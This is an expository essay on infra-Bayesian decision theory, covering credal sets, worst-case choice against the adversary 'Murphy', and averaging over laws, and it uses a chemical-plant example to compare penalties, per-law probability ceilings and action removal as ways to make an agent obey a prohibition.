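# Infra-Bayesian agents and prohibitions under worst-case reasoning

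## Background: sets of probabilities and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of agents that must learn and act in a world they cannot describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, published its foundations in August 2020 in a series of posts that opens with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Kosoy supplied almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel fleshed out the proof sketches and wrote the text. An infra-Bayesian agent represents its uncertainty with sets of probability distributions, rather than the single distribution an ordinary Bayesian agent uses, and judges a course of action by its worst expected result under any distribution in a set.

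The theory grew out of Kosoy's wider programme of proving theorems about how an AI will behave in environments that nobody has fully specified. People would like to prove, for example, that such an AI will obey a prohibition.

### Environments, policies and loss

The setting is reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by acting and observing what follows. Brittany Gelb's *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) starts with the example of a bird that has three levers. At each time-step the bird presses a lever (the action), and either seeds fall from a feeder or nothing happens (the observation). A history is the sequence of actions and observations so far.

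An **environment** is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation after any history of actions and observations. These probabilities may depend on the past. For example, a lever could pay out half the time if the bird used it last time, and every time otherwise. A **policy** is a rule that specifies what the agent does after every possible history. An environment and a policy together determine the probability of every history, which is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and observations. If the bird tosses a coin to choose between levers 1 and 2, and lever 1 yields seeds with probability 0.8, then the history "lever 1, no seeds" has probability 1/2 × 0.2 = 0.1.

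**Loss** is the number the agent wants to keep low. Say that a step with seeds costs 0 and a step without them costs 1. Writing ℓ₀, ℓ₁, ℓ₂ and so on for the losses at successive steps, the total loss of a history is

L = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A γ close to 1 makes for a far-sighted agent, and the factor in front keeps the total between 0 and 1. The expected loss of a policy in an environment is the average of L over all histories, each weighted by its probability. Economists usually speak of utility, which the agent wants to keep high, but with utility set to 1 minus loss the two ways of talking come to the same thing.

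A Bayesian agent that doesn't know which environment it is in gives a prior probability to each environment on its list of hypotheses. In an example Gelb adapts from Marcus Hutter, there are two environments. In the first, going left at the first step leads to heaven (loss 0 at every later step) and going right leads to hell (loss 1 at every later step). The second swaps the directions. If the agent gives probability 0.4 to the first and 0.6 to the second, left has an expected loss of 0.6 and right of 0.4, so it goes right. After a single observation, Bayes' rule moves all the probability to the environment the agent is in.

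### Why the true environment is missing from the list

This works well as long as the true environment has some positive probability in the prior, however small, which learning theorists call the realizable case. A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then implies that if the agent keeps to its policy, its predictions converge on the true probabilities of what it will see. It may still hold false beliefs about what would have happened had it acted differently. A situation is **non-realizable** when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. In that case the theorem doesn't apply, and a Bayesian agent can stay confidently wrong.

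Non-realizability is the normal case for anything that acts in the real world. Gelb gives the reasons in a companion essay, *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*. No learner can start with every conceivable environment among its hypotheses, because the no-free-lunch theorems rule out learning from a class that broad. The hypotheses it does include must require little enough computation for the agent to use, but computing the world takes a lot, partly because the world contains other agents, some of them at least as complex as this one.

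The world also contains the agent itself, and Kosoy explained why this is a difficulty in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. An agent told exactly what it is about to do may do the opposite. The difficulty can also be put in terms of computation. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be smaller than the agent, and a hypothesis containing a full copy of the agent would be too big. The problem also affects idealized reasoners such as Solomonoff induction, a theoretical predictor that weighs every computable hypothesis. It needs a device that solves the halting problem, and as Kosoy and Appel point out, none of the hypotheses it considers can contain such a device.

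A commenter under Gelb's essay doubted that any of this matters for learning. A learner can identify a hypothesis that it can't feasibly simulate. Suppose it must find out which of two functions is labelling graphs. One returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are intractable to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by submitting a single graph of n points in which every point is connected to every other. The first function returns n and the second returns 1.

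A reply in the same thread accepted the example but called the point mostly immaterial because, outside contrived cases, nobody will find a class of hypotheses that people can write down, that an agent can feasibly learn, and that contains an exact description of the universe. This is a judgement of plausibility that no theorem supports. Still, the counterexample works only because the learner was given a list of two hypotheses that included the true one, and nobody can provide such a list for the real world.

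Kosoy and Appel therefore set a weaker goal. An agent that can't learn its environment may still learn some property of it. Suppose the world is an endless string of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0, while the odd-numbered ones come from a process far beyond the agent's computing power. To exploit the pattern in the even bits, the agent needs a hypothesis that fixes them and leaves the odd bits open. No single probability distribution can do this, because any distribution also assigns definite probabilities to the odd bits.

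On AXRP, Filan asked why the agent shouldn't take all the distributions that fit the pattern and average over them. Kosoy answered that the average is again a single distribution, with definite predictions about bits the agent cannot predict. And since the agent must be able to compute that distribution, it ends up certain that the whole world is simple to compute, which is false.

### Ellsberg's urn

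Economists had encountered the need for open hypotheses long before, in a much smaller setting. In 1921, Frank Knight distinguished measurable risk from unmeasurable uncertainty. **Knightian uncertainty** is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. The standard example comes from *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961).

An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in a proportion that nobody reveals. Someone draws one ball. The chance of red is 1/3, but the chance of black could be any number λ from 0 to 2/3, with yellow taking up the rest. Listing the probabilities in the order red, black, yellow, everything the gambler knows fits into one set:

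C = { (1/3, λ, 2/3 − λ) : 0 ≤ λ ≤ 2/3 }

Now consider four bets, each of which pays $100 if it wins and nothing if it loses.

| Bet on | Expected winnings | Worst case over C |
|---|---|---|
| red | $33.33 | $33.33 |
| black | $100 × λ | $0, at λ = 0 |
| red or yellow | $100 × (1 − λ) | $33.33, at λ = 2/3 |
| black or yellow | $66.67 | $66.67 |

Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred red to black and also "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". No single distribution yields both preferences, because the first implies that black is less likely than red and the second implies the opposite. The last column of the table yields both.

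The set C is a **credal set**, meaning a closed convex set of probability distributions, all treated as possible and none as more likely than another. Closed means that the set includes its edges (here λ = 0 and λ = 2/3), so that it has a worst member. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two of its members. Including these averages doesn't change the worst case, because the expected loss under an average lies between the expected losses under the two distributions being averaged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* gives the usual way to read probabilities off such a set, which is to assign each event a lower envelope and an upper envelope, the lowest and highest probabilities that members of the set give it. For black these are 0 and 2/3, and for red both are 1/3.

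Ellsberg described people as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates suggested. He did not conclude that they are, or should be, complete pessimists. His rule took a weighted average of a bet's value on the best estimate and its value in the worst case, and any weight on the worst case produces the common pattern. A minority of his subjects deliberately chose the ambiguous bets, and he thought them no less reasonable. The urn is good evidence that an agent can need more than one distribution, but the claim that the agent should then consider only the worst one requires a separate argument.

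### The maximin rule

That rule got its axiomatic footing from Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). In their theory a person facing several options values an option f at

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P

and picks the option with the highest value. This is the maximin rule. In terms of loss it becomes minimax: choose whatever makes the highest expected loss over C as low as possible. With loss counted as 1 minus the winnings in hundreds of dollars, the bet on red has a worst-case expected loss of 2/3 and the bet on black of 1.

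Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person chooses in this way exactly when their preferences satisfy a short list of conditions. Most of these, such as transitivity and completeness, are familiar from ordinary expected utility. One of the others is uncertainty aversion, a liking for hedges. In the urn example, a bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth $0 in the worst case. But a fair coin toss between the two bets is worth $33.33 whatever λ is, because any change in λ that lowers the value of one bet raises the value of the other by the same amount.

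Hedging is also why the classical independence axiom must be dropped. The axiom requires a preference between two options to survive when both are mixed with any third option, but the third option may hedge one and not the other. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only for mixtures with a constant, an option that pays the same whatever happens and so cannot hedge anything. They also show that the preferences determine the set C uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

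Two years later the statistician Peter Walley developed a full theory of lower and upper probabilities in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. He interpreted them as betting behaviour. The lower probability of an event is the most a person would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the event occurs, and the upper probability is the least they would sell one for. At prices in between, they would neither buy nor sell. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* surveys models of this kind in statistics, psychology, philosophy and behavioural economics.

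Kosoy didn't claim to have invented any of this. She told AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when she began, and that the main novelty was connecting it with reinforcement learning. In that setting, the agent chooses a whole policy instead of a single bet like Ellsberg's gambler. It also holds many sets as rival hypotheses (later posts call them laws) and learns which fit. If the real world lies inside one of the sets, the agent can learn this and exploit it.

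### Betting against a predictor

Gelb uses a small game to show the benefit of the worst-case rule. The game has two yes-or-no questions, and all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Omega, a very good predictor, picks one question and asks a player, who may bet yes, bet no, or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian. Whichever question Omega asks, Bob gives one of the two answers a probability of at least 1/2, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents by betting on it, and he bets. He reasonably assumes that his bet doesn't change the right answer. But Omega foresees how Bob would answer each question. Bob would be right on both only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega asks him one he would get wrong. His average result is 0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1, a loss of 47.5 cents a round.

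Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has Knightian uncertainty about how Omega picks. Her credal set contains every joint distribution of answers and questions that keeps the four combinations equally likely. For any bets she plans, some distribution in the set has Omega picking against her, so the worst-case value of betting is negative. Declining is worth zero under every distribution in the set, so she declines.

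Ingrid's caution can cost her money. If a harmless stranger had been choosing the questions by coin toss, she would, with the same set, have turned down 5 cents a round for no benefit. In return, her expected result is guaranteed to be no worse than the figure she computed, as long as the truth is somewhere in her set. She does not need to know which member is true. All the guarantees that Kosoy and Appel look for have this form, which is why they prefer the worst case to a milder rule.

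### What a prohibition asks for

From here on, a **prohibition** is a requirement that an agent not bring about a named kind of event, whatever else it would gain by doing so. An ordinary loss function contains no such requirement. Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and must never vent gas over the town. Its designers assign venting a loss of 1, and skipping a safety check reduces the loss by 0.01. An agent that minimizes expected loss will skip the check whenever it estimates that doing so raises the chance of venting by less than one percentage point. The designers intended a prohibition, but the agent weighs venting against other losses using its own probabilities. If the true environment is not among its hypotheses, those probabilities may have little to do with how often gas will actually escape.

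A worst-case agent can instead consider the highest probability of venting under any environment in its set. If the true environment is in the set, the real probability is no higher. So the agent could keep venting rare without knowing in detail how the plant works, which the Bayesian agent cannot do.

Worst-case choice is only a start, though. The truth may lie outside every set the agent holds. A set wide enough to be safe may allow venting under every policy, so that the worst case no longer distinguishes a careful policy from a reckless one. The worst-case agent can still accept a higher chance of venting in exchange for a lower loss elsewhere, just as the Bayesian agent did. Whether a prohibition can bind the agent while its models are incomplete depends on how the prohibition enters the agent's reasoning. It also depends on whether the prohibition stays there as evidence comes in, and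 when the world predicts the agent or contains it.

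## How an infra-Bayesian agent evaluates a policy

An infra-Bayesian agent scores every policy and adopts the one with the lowest score. To score a policy, it finds the policy's worst-case loss under each of its hypotheses, then averages these losses using a prior. If the designers express a prohibition as a large loss, the averaging can dilute that loss.

### Laws

A hypothesis in this theory is a **law**, which fixes some regularities of the world and leaves the rest to Knightian uncertainty. A crisp law Λ maps each policy π to a credal set Λ(π) of probability distributions over complete histories. The policy must be an input because what happens depends partly on what the agent does. Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) models perfect predictors with fuzzy laws, which allow distributions whose probabilities sum to less than one.

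A set of environments can define a law. Each environment, combined with π, yields one distribution over histories. Λ(π) contains these distributions, all their weighted averages, and the limits needed to make the set closed. If there is only one environment, Λ(π) has a single member and the law is an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis.

Nobody can write out an infinite set of environments one by one. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, uses a more compact form with four ingredients:

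- a set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions;
- for every state s and action a, a credal set T(s, a) of distributions over the next state;
- a rule that gives the observation the agent receives in each state.

Here T(s, a) is the set of transitions that the law allows, whereas in standard reinforcement learning it would be a single distribution.

The chemical plant from the earlier example has two states, "sealed" and "vented", and two actions, "check" and "skip". Checking keeps the plant sealed. After a skipped check, the chance of venting is between 0 and 0.002, so T(sealed, skip) contains every distribution that gives venting a probability in that range. The law doesn't specify where in the range the chance lies or whether it stays constant. As long as it stays within the range, the chance could rise every Tuesday or follow a pattern no computer could calculate,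 and the environment would still satisfy the law. A law with two states can therefore be true of a plant far too complicated for the agent to model.

Such ranges can come from merging states. Suppose an engineer's full model distinguishes new, scuffed and worn valves, with venting chances of 0, 0.001 and 0.002 after a skipped check. An agent that can't track valve condition can merge them into one state, "sealed". T(sealed, skip) then contains the three distributions and all their weighted averages, so the chance of venting ranges from 0 to 0.002. The merged law still holds for the plant, so any upper limit on loss that the agent derives from it does too.

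Every crisp law can take this form, though for some laws each state must record an environment and the whole history to date.

### One round against Murphy

To score a policy under a law, the agent reasons as if an adversary picked the environment. Kosoy and Appel call this adversary **Murphy**. The order of play is as follows. The agent first fixes its whole policy, and Murphy knows it. In each round the agent takes the action its policy prescribes. Murphy then picks a distribution from T(s, a), chance draws the next state from that distribution, and the agent receives the observation that goes with the new state. Only the law limits Murphy, who aims to make the agent's expected loss over its whole lifetime as high as possible. The loss of policy π under law Λ is therefore

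L(π, Λ) = the maximum, over all P in Λ(π), of the expected value of L under P

where L is the discounted total loss of a history. Murphy is just a vivid way of describing this maximum, and nothing in the theory requires the world to be hostile.

Because Murphy maximizes the agent's lifetime loss, he doesn't always choose the worst distribution available in the current round. Matolcsi points out that Murphy may choose milder distributions for a while if this teaches the agent something false that leads to greater losses later. The agent needs a policy that also limits its loss under this kind of deception.

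A policy's value also depends on what Murphy knows when choosing. In Ellsberg's urn, tossing a fair coin to decide between a bet on black and a bet on yellow was worth $33.33 whatever the proportion of black balls, assuming somebody filled the urn before the toss. A law can represent this by having Murphy fill the urn in a first round, which fixes a hidden state, and the gambler bet in a second. If another law lets Murphy choose the proportion after seeing the bet, Murphy will leave out whichever color the gambler bet on, and the coin toss is worth nothing. Both laws allow the same range of proportions, so whoever writes a law has to get the order of events right as well as the range.

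*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes what it calls the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. One test used a bandit, a machine with several levers, or arms, that give rewards at different rates. Arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown mechanism could reset both probabilities at every step. With loss counted as 1 minus reward, the worst-case expected loss per pull is 0.7 for arm 1 and 0.6 for arm 2, so the agent pulls arm 2 every time. It would keep doing so even if arm 1 had given more reward for a long while, because the law still allows arm 1's probability to drop to 0.3 on the next pull.

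The infra-Bayesian agent had a better worst case than the Bayesian agents in this test, each of which was certain that the truth lay at one corner of the permitted range. But a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also have chosen arm 2, as the paper acknowledges, so the test illustrates the rule without showing that it beats a sensible Bayesian. The test also shows that an agent whose only hypothesis is this law has nothing to learn from experience.

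### Averaging over laws

To learn, the agent needs several laws. Kosoy told Filan that at this level the theory works just like Bayesianism, with a prior over hypotheses, except that each hypothesis is now a convex set. If the laws are Λ₁, Λ₂ and so on, with prior weights w₁, w₂ and so on that sum to 1, then

score(π) = w₁ L(π, Λ₁) + w₂ L(π, Λ₂) + …

A policy that minimizes this score is infra-Bayes-optimal. It also minimizes the weighted average of regret, its shortfall against the best policy for each law, because that average is the score minus a constant. It is as if a lottery, with the prior as its odds, decided which law binds Murphy, and only Murphy saw the result. The agent needs one policy that does well on average over the draws, and such a policy will usually include some experimenting to find out which law is in force.

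Suppose the plant's agent holds two laws and must decide once whether to check the valve. Under the first law, which has weight 0.95, the valve is sound and the chance of venting after a skipped check is at most 0.002. Under the second, which has weight 0.05, the valve is worn and that chance is at most 0.1. Venting incurs a loss of 1. A check incurs a loss of 0.01 and rules out venting.

| | Check | Skip |
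|---|---|---|
| Worst case if the valve is sound (weight 0.95) | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Worst case if the valve is worn (weight 0.05) | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Score: weighted sum of the two | 0.01 | 0.0069 |
| For comparison: worst case over both laws at once | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The agent skips the check, even though one of its own hypotheses allows a 10% chance of gassing the town. It would check only if the weight of the worn-valve law rose above about 8%, where 0.002 + 0.098w reaches 0.01. A Bayesian who assumed the middle of each range (0.001 and 0.05) would check only above about 18%. Taking the worst case inside each law makes the agent more careful than this Bayesian, but it still weighs the risk of venting against the drawback of checking, and it skips the check if the prior weight of the worn-valve law is low enough. An agent that took the worst case over both laws would check regardless of their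 weights.

The infra-Bayesian agent therefore guards fully against every possibility that a law leaves open, regardless of likelihood, but it guards against each law only in proportion to that law's weight. Designers who want the agent to guard fully against the worn valve, however unlikely a worn valve is, must include it in the same law as the sound one.

Aryal and colleagues explicitly define the two ways of combining sets. A classical mixture is the set of all averages formed by taking one member from each set and weighting them by the prior. Because Murphy can choose each member separately, the mixture's worst case is exactly the weighted sum in the formula above. A Knightian mixture is the union of the sets, without weights, so its worst case is the worst member of any set. Skipping the check scores 0.0069 under the classical mixture and 0.1 under the Knightian mixture. Designers can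 nest the two operations to assume the worst case on some questions and average over others using prior weights.

The agent averages over laws, which means assigning them exact probabilities, even though it declines to assign exact probabilities inside a law. One justification starts from a prior that favours simple hypotheses, like the one in Solomonoff induction. These hypotheses are complete descriptions of the world, and most are too complicated for the agent to work with. Each can be replaced by a coarser law that the agent can handle, as in the merging of valves, which inherits the hypothesis's weight. The resulting list still won't contain the truth, but it probably contains a usable coarse description of it.

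It also makes practical sense for the agent to give less weight to complicated laws, because they take longer to learn and an agent with unlimited laws on its list can't do well on all of them equally fast. The theory also allows a set of priors instead of a single one, and Murphy picks the worst prior from the set. If the set contains every possible assignment of weights, the agent is back to taking the worst case over all its laws.

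### Is such an agent paralysed by pessimism?

One objection to worst-case reasoning is that an agent that always plans for the worst possible outcome will never get anything useful done. A person who planned this way for the next minute, for example, would have to plan for a stroke.

The formula removes some of this worry. Suppose the agent also holds a law under which everything is lost whatever it does. That law adds the same amount to every policy's score, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Disasters that leave the agent a little to choose are more troublesome. If a meteor is about to strike, for example, there may still be time to say goodbye to friends. The meteor barely affects the agent's choice if it belongs to a separate law with a tiny weight. But if the agent's main law lets Murphy decide whether the meteor comes, and its arrival is the worst thing that can happen under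 any policy, Murphy always sends it. The agent then plans as if the meteor were certain and spends its time saying goodbye.

The main reply is that the agent can learn laws that limit how bad things get. One such law might put the chance of a stroke in the next minute below one in a million. The agent can hold many such laws, with different limits, and learn from experience which ones to rely on.

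Matolcsi's proof for bandits shows how this works. A suitable policy mostly plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the other actions now and then, at a rate that falls but never reaches zero. Suppose some law on the list is true, and the best action under that law has a worst-case loss of 0.3 per round. Whatever Murphy does, that action's average loss can't stay above 0.3 in the long run. The agent will prefer another action only if that action has done at least as well, so Murphy can make a bad action look good only by letting the agent do well with it. In this setting, a sufficiently patient agent does about as well as if it had known the law from the start, and it is pessimistic only about what the law leaves open.

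How much the remaining pessimism reduces the agent's performance depends on where the designers put it. Aryal and colleagues measured this in a second bandit, in which one arm paid out with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. The better-paying arm also had a chance of producing a reward of −1000 in "risky" worlds, but not in "safe" ones. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm paid better, but it combined "safe" and "risky" in a Knightian mixture.

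When 99% of the worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe rate of 4%, compared with 65% for a greedy Bayesian agent that started out 99% sure the world was safe. A greedy Bayesian with the correct prior did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian. When 99% of the worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian with the correct prior had a rate of 1.5%. But the infra-Bayesian's median shortfall, compared with a player who knew the true world, was 39.6, and the Bayesian's was 0.4. Pulling the worse arm in a safe world lowers expected reward by 0.4, so these shortfalls are equivalent to 99 such pulls for the infra-Bayesian and one for the Bayesian.

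That is very close to the paralysis the objection describes, and the Knightian mixture produced it. If the designers had given "safe" and "risky" prior weights, the agent would have had no Knightian uncertainty left and would have been a Bayesian. The experiment thus compares two extremes and doesn't test the agent the reply describes, which has a range of laws with different limits on the danger.

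Matolcsi also describes a failure that is almost the reverse of paralysis. An agent has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, but it has no laws about weather or money. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as one would expect with Murphy in charge. Then the rain stops, which could be a trick to lure the agent into touching the stove, so it keeps its hands away. Next it finds a coin in its pocket, and the sunshine and the coin together are worth more to it than an unburnt hand.

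Suppose the good luck is worth 3 to the agent and a burn takes away 2. If Murphy staged the luck in order to cause the burn, the agent would still come out 1 ahead, so Murphy would never do it. The worst case therefore lies in some other history, and the agent's score is the same whatever its policy prescribes after the good luck, even if that is touching the stove.

Matolcsi calls the story somewhat unfair because it requires a good deal of luck that none of the agent's laws explains. If some law accounts for most of the luck, the small remainder could again be bait, and the agent leaves the stove alone. The story still matters for prohibitions, because the plant's agent might reliably avoid venting in bad times but have no reason to avoid it during an unexplained run of good luck.

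The best remedy Matolcsi had heard of is a family of laws saying that the stove always burns and everything else causes an average loss of at most c, with many values of c. An agent that holds these laws can attribute good luck to a low c and keep avoiding the stove. But both ways of defining the average have problems. If the law averages over a fixed number of rounds, an environment with longer and longer good and bad spells will eventually violate it. If it averages over the agent's whole life, it has to depend on the discount factor γ, which sets how long that life effectively is, and then learning can break down. For example, a law might say that the stove can burn the agent only for a number of rounds equal to half its effective life, and after that turns things to gold. The agent can test this law only by touching the stove for half its effective life. (If the limit were a fixed number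 of burns instead, a sufficiently far-sighted agent could accept the burns needed to test it.) Matolcsi saw no third way of writing such a law. So the reply to the charge of pessimism works for dangers that a law can limit round by round, but it is incomplete for good and bad luck in general.

### Situations worse than disorder

Roger Dearnaley, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks Murphy's pessimism is right in ordinary circumstances but wrong in terrible ones. He sees three good reasons for pessimism in ordinary circumstances. Anything an agent doesn't understand about the world adds noise to its plans, which usually makes a good plan worse. An agent that searches for the best option also tends to pick one whose value it has overestimated. And most everyday surroundings, such as a city or a human body, are already so well ordered that a random change will almost certainly do harm.

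All of this assumes that random disruption would make the present situation worse. On a multiple-choice test with five options per question, random guessing scores 20%, so somebody who is scoring 5% would do better by randomizing some of the answers. A minefield is worse than a wasteland, and a meteorite shower would improve it by setting off some of the mines. Dearnaley's extreme case is a world that a powerful optimizer has arranged to produce as much suffering as possible. Random disruption would very likely help there, but Murphy's agent expects it to make matters worse. Dearnaley grants that such situations are rare, because they take deliberate effort to create, but he thinks an AI with exactly the wrong intuitions about them would be extremely dangerous.

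The test is the weakest of his examples. If the agent knows that guessing scores 20%, it has no Knightian uncertainty about guessing, and Murphy can't interfere. The objection applies when the agent knows how bad things are now but not what disruption would do. Suppose the machinery produces a utility of −3 a day, and sabotaging it could lead to anything between −5 and 0. A worst-case agent leaves the machinery running. It would sabotage the machinery if it had learned a law that damaged machines do less of whatever they were built to do. The theory allows the agent to hold such a law but doesn't guarantee that it will have learned it in time.

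Dearnaley proposes a repair he calls Meso-Bayesianism. It sets the utility of complete disorder to zero and has Murphy push the outcome towards zero from either side, instead of always pushing it down. In the example, Murphy would now pick 0 from the range between −5 and 0, and the agent would throw the wrench. Murphy would also oppose anyone trying to build a world of suffering.

He says he doesn't know what the change would do to the theory's proofs, but a small variation on the example shows that the agent would lose its guarantee. If throwing the wrench could lead to anything between −5 and −2, the changed agent would evaluate it at −2, the value closest to zero and the best in the range. It would throw the wrench expecting −2 and might get −5, when it could have had −3 by doing nothing. At a plant that was already leaking, this agent would judge every risky intervention by its least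 bad possible outcome.

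## Three ways to state a prohibition, and what each guarantees

So far the plant's designers have prohibited venting only by attaching a loss to it. They could instead cap the probability of venting and have the agent check that cap separately from the loss. Or they could remove the dangerous actions from the agent's options.

Of the three, only the attached loss is part of infra-Bayesianism as published. The agent in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introductory sequence, minimizes a single expected loss by the minimax rule, so its designers must express everything they care about in that loss. A separate ceiling is an extension of the theory. Removing actions requires no new mathematics, because designers already supply the list of actions, but the theory has no rule for choosing which ones to remove, and any such rule is also an extension. The plant examples below use invented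 numbers.

Let V be the forbidden event, here the escape of gas at any time. The **upper probability of violation** for a policy π under a law Λ is

U(π, Λ) = the maximum, over all P in Λ(π), of P(V)

This is the chance of venting if Murphy cared about nothing except venting, and it limits the real chance whenever the law is true.

### A penalty in the loss

The designers can add a penalty K to the loss of every history in which V happens. The agent then minimizes the worst-case expected value of the ordinary loss plus the penalty. Suppose it holds one law and can choose among three policies. Losses are in thousands of dollars, and each policy's ordinary loss is the same in every environment, so Murphy's only decision is how often gas escapes.

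| Policy | Ordinary loss | Upper probability of venting | Worst case with penalty K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip all checks | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1K |
| Make quick checks | 2 | 0.02 | 2 + 0.02K |
| Shut down and inspect | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The agent skips the checks if K is below 25, makes quick checks if K is between 25 and 400, and shuts the plant down if K is above 400. If designers put the damage from venting at $300,000, the agent accepts up to a 2% chance of gassing the town, because removing that chance would cost another $8,000 and is worth only $6,000 at their price.

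A penalty does give a guarantee, though. Suppose some policy rules venting out entirely and has a worst-case loss of c. The agent will never choose a policy whose worst case is higher than c. If ordinary losses are never negative, K times the probability of venting can't exceed c either, so the chosen policy has

U(π, Λ) ≤ c / K

With c = 10 and K = 400, the limit is 0.025. To lower it to 1 in 10,000, the designers would have to set K at 100,000, or $100 million.

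Why not just set K enormous and be done with it? In the table that would work, because shutting down makes venting impossible. Real plants seldom offer such an option. If every policy leaves some chance of venting, then at K = 100,000 the agent will pay up to $10,000 to lower that chance from 0.0200 to 0.0199. As K grows further, ordinary losses do little more than break ties, and the plant may never produce anything. Some designers might want exactly that, but they should know that they are choosing it. (In the physicalist version of the theory, the monotonicity principle also makes certain penalties impossible to write at all.)

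### How a worse disaster can hide a violation

A weakness of the limit c / K is that c includes every disaster the law allows, even those unrelated to gas.

Suppose the plant stands beside a river. The law lets Murphy choose between a dry year and a flood, which destroys $100,000 worth of equipment and leaves nothing in the tanks to vent. The designers have set K at 50. Gas never escapes under a careful policy, but it can escape in a dry year under a reckless one.

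| | Flood | Dry year | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful policy | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Reckless policy | 100 | 50 | 100 |

Murphy chooses a flood under either policy, so the possible violation doesn't add to the agent's worst-case loss, and the agent is indifferent between the two. If the reckless policy saved even $1,000 in a flood year, the agent would strictly prefer it, because its worst-case loss would be 99 rather than 100. The agent could then violate the prohibition if the year turned out dry.

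This masking happens because Murphy can choose only one of the two disasters. If gas could also escape during the flood, the reckless policy would have a worst case of 150 and the agent would avoid it. Matolcsi's story of the hot stove is similar, with an unlucky life in place of the flood.

In this example a K above 100 would make the agent careful. But suppose that in a dry year the reckless policy vents with a probability of at most q. The penalty then contributes at most qK to the expected loss, which doesn't change the worst case as long as it is below 100. Even with K = 1,000, the agent could accept a chance of venting of up to 10% without increasing its worst-case loss. The designers would have to find the largest loss that their law allows for any reason and scale the penalty to that. Every time they widened the law as a precaution, they would have to raise the penalty again.

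A ceiling on U avoids all this because the agent computes U separately, as if Murphy chose again with venting as his only aim. The flood doesn't affect this calculation. Murphy chooses the dry year and makes the gas escape, so the reckless policy has an upper probability of 1 and fails any ceiling below 1.

### A ceiling for each law

Under a single law, an agent with a ceiling δ picks the policy with the lowest worst-case loss among those with U(π, Λ) ≤ δ. In the three-policy table, a ceiling of 0.05 excludes skipping the checks without anyone having to assign a value to the town. The agent then makes quick checks because their worst-case loss is lower than that of shutting down.

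An agent with several laws needs a decision about how to combine them. Since it already averages losses using its prior over laws, the natural thing would be to average the upper probabilities too. Suppose the sound-valve law has weight 0.9 and the worn-valve law has weight 0.1, and that some policy has upper probabilities of 0.01 and 0.9 under them. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099

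The policy satisfies a ceiling of 0.1, even though gas escapes nine times out of ten under one of the agent's hypotheses. In general, an averaged ceiling of δ guarantees only that the upper probability under a law of weight w is at most δ / w. For the worn-valve law, which has weight 0.1, this bound is 0.1 / 0.1 = 1, which any probability satisfies. Penalties have the same problem, because averaging weakens their limit for a law of weight w from c / K to c / (wK).

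The repair is to require

U(π, Λᵢ) ≤ δ for every law Λᵢ on the list

and to go on using the prior for ordinary losses. In the terms that Aryal and colleagues use, the designers combine the laws in a Knightian mixture for the prohibition and in a classical mixture for everything else. The resulting guarantee is a strong one. If the true environment satisfies any law on the list, the chance of a violation is at most δ, and it doesn't matter which law that is or how little weight it had.

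Under separate ceilings, the agent can still inspect a valve and skip later checks only if it looks sound, rather than treat every valve as worn. If inspection misses a worn valve 5% of the time, this policy's upper probability under the worn-valve law is at most 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045, which is within the ceiling.

Inspection doesn't help, however, if a law allows a violation whatever the agent does. Such a law might not constrain the valve at all, so Murphy can burst it at any moment. Every policy then has an upper probability of violation of 1 under that law. This is harmless when the agent only averages losses, but if each law has its own ceiling, one such law rules out every policy, even with a weight of one in a billion.

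Laws like this would be hard to exclude, because the main reply to the objection that the agent is too pessimistic relies on the agent holding many laws, some looser than others. If each law has its own ceiling, the loosest law determines what the agent may do.

The designers could patch this in several ways, each with a drawback. They could ignore laws whose weight is below some cutoff, but then the prohibition again depends on a prior that they may not trust. They could limit only the avoidable part of the risk, by comparing U(π, Λ) with the lowest upper probability that any policy achieves under the same law. A law that allows venting no matter what the agent does would then rule out no policy. But two laws can still conflict. Suppose that opening the relief valve vents gas over the town under one law, and leaving it shut bursts the tank under the other. Each action then has an avoidable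 risk of 1 under one of the laws, and even a coin toss that Murphy can't foresee has an avoidable risk of 1/2 under both. The designers could also name a fallback, such as shutting down, for cases in which no policy meets the ceiling. That may well be sensible, but the fallback doesn't meet the ceiling either, so its safety rests on the designers' own judgement.

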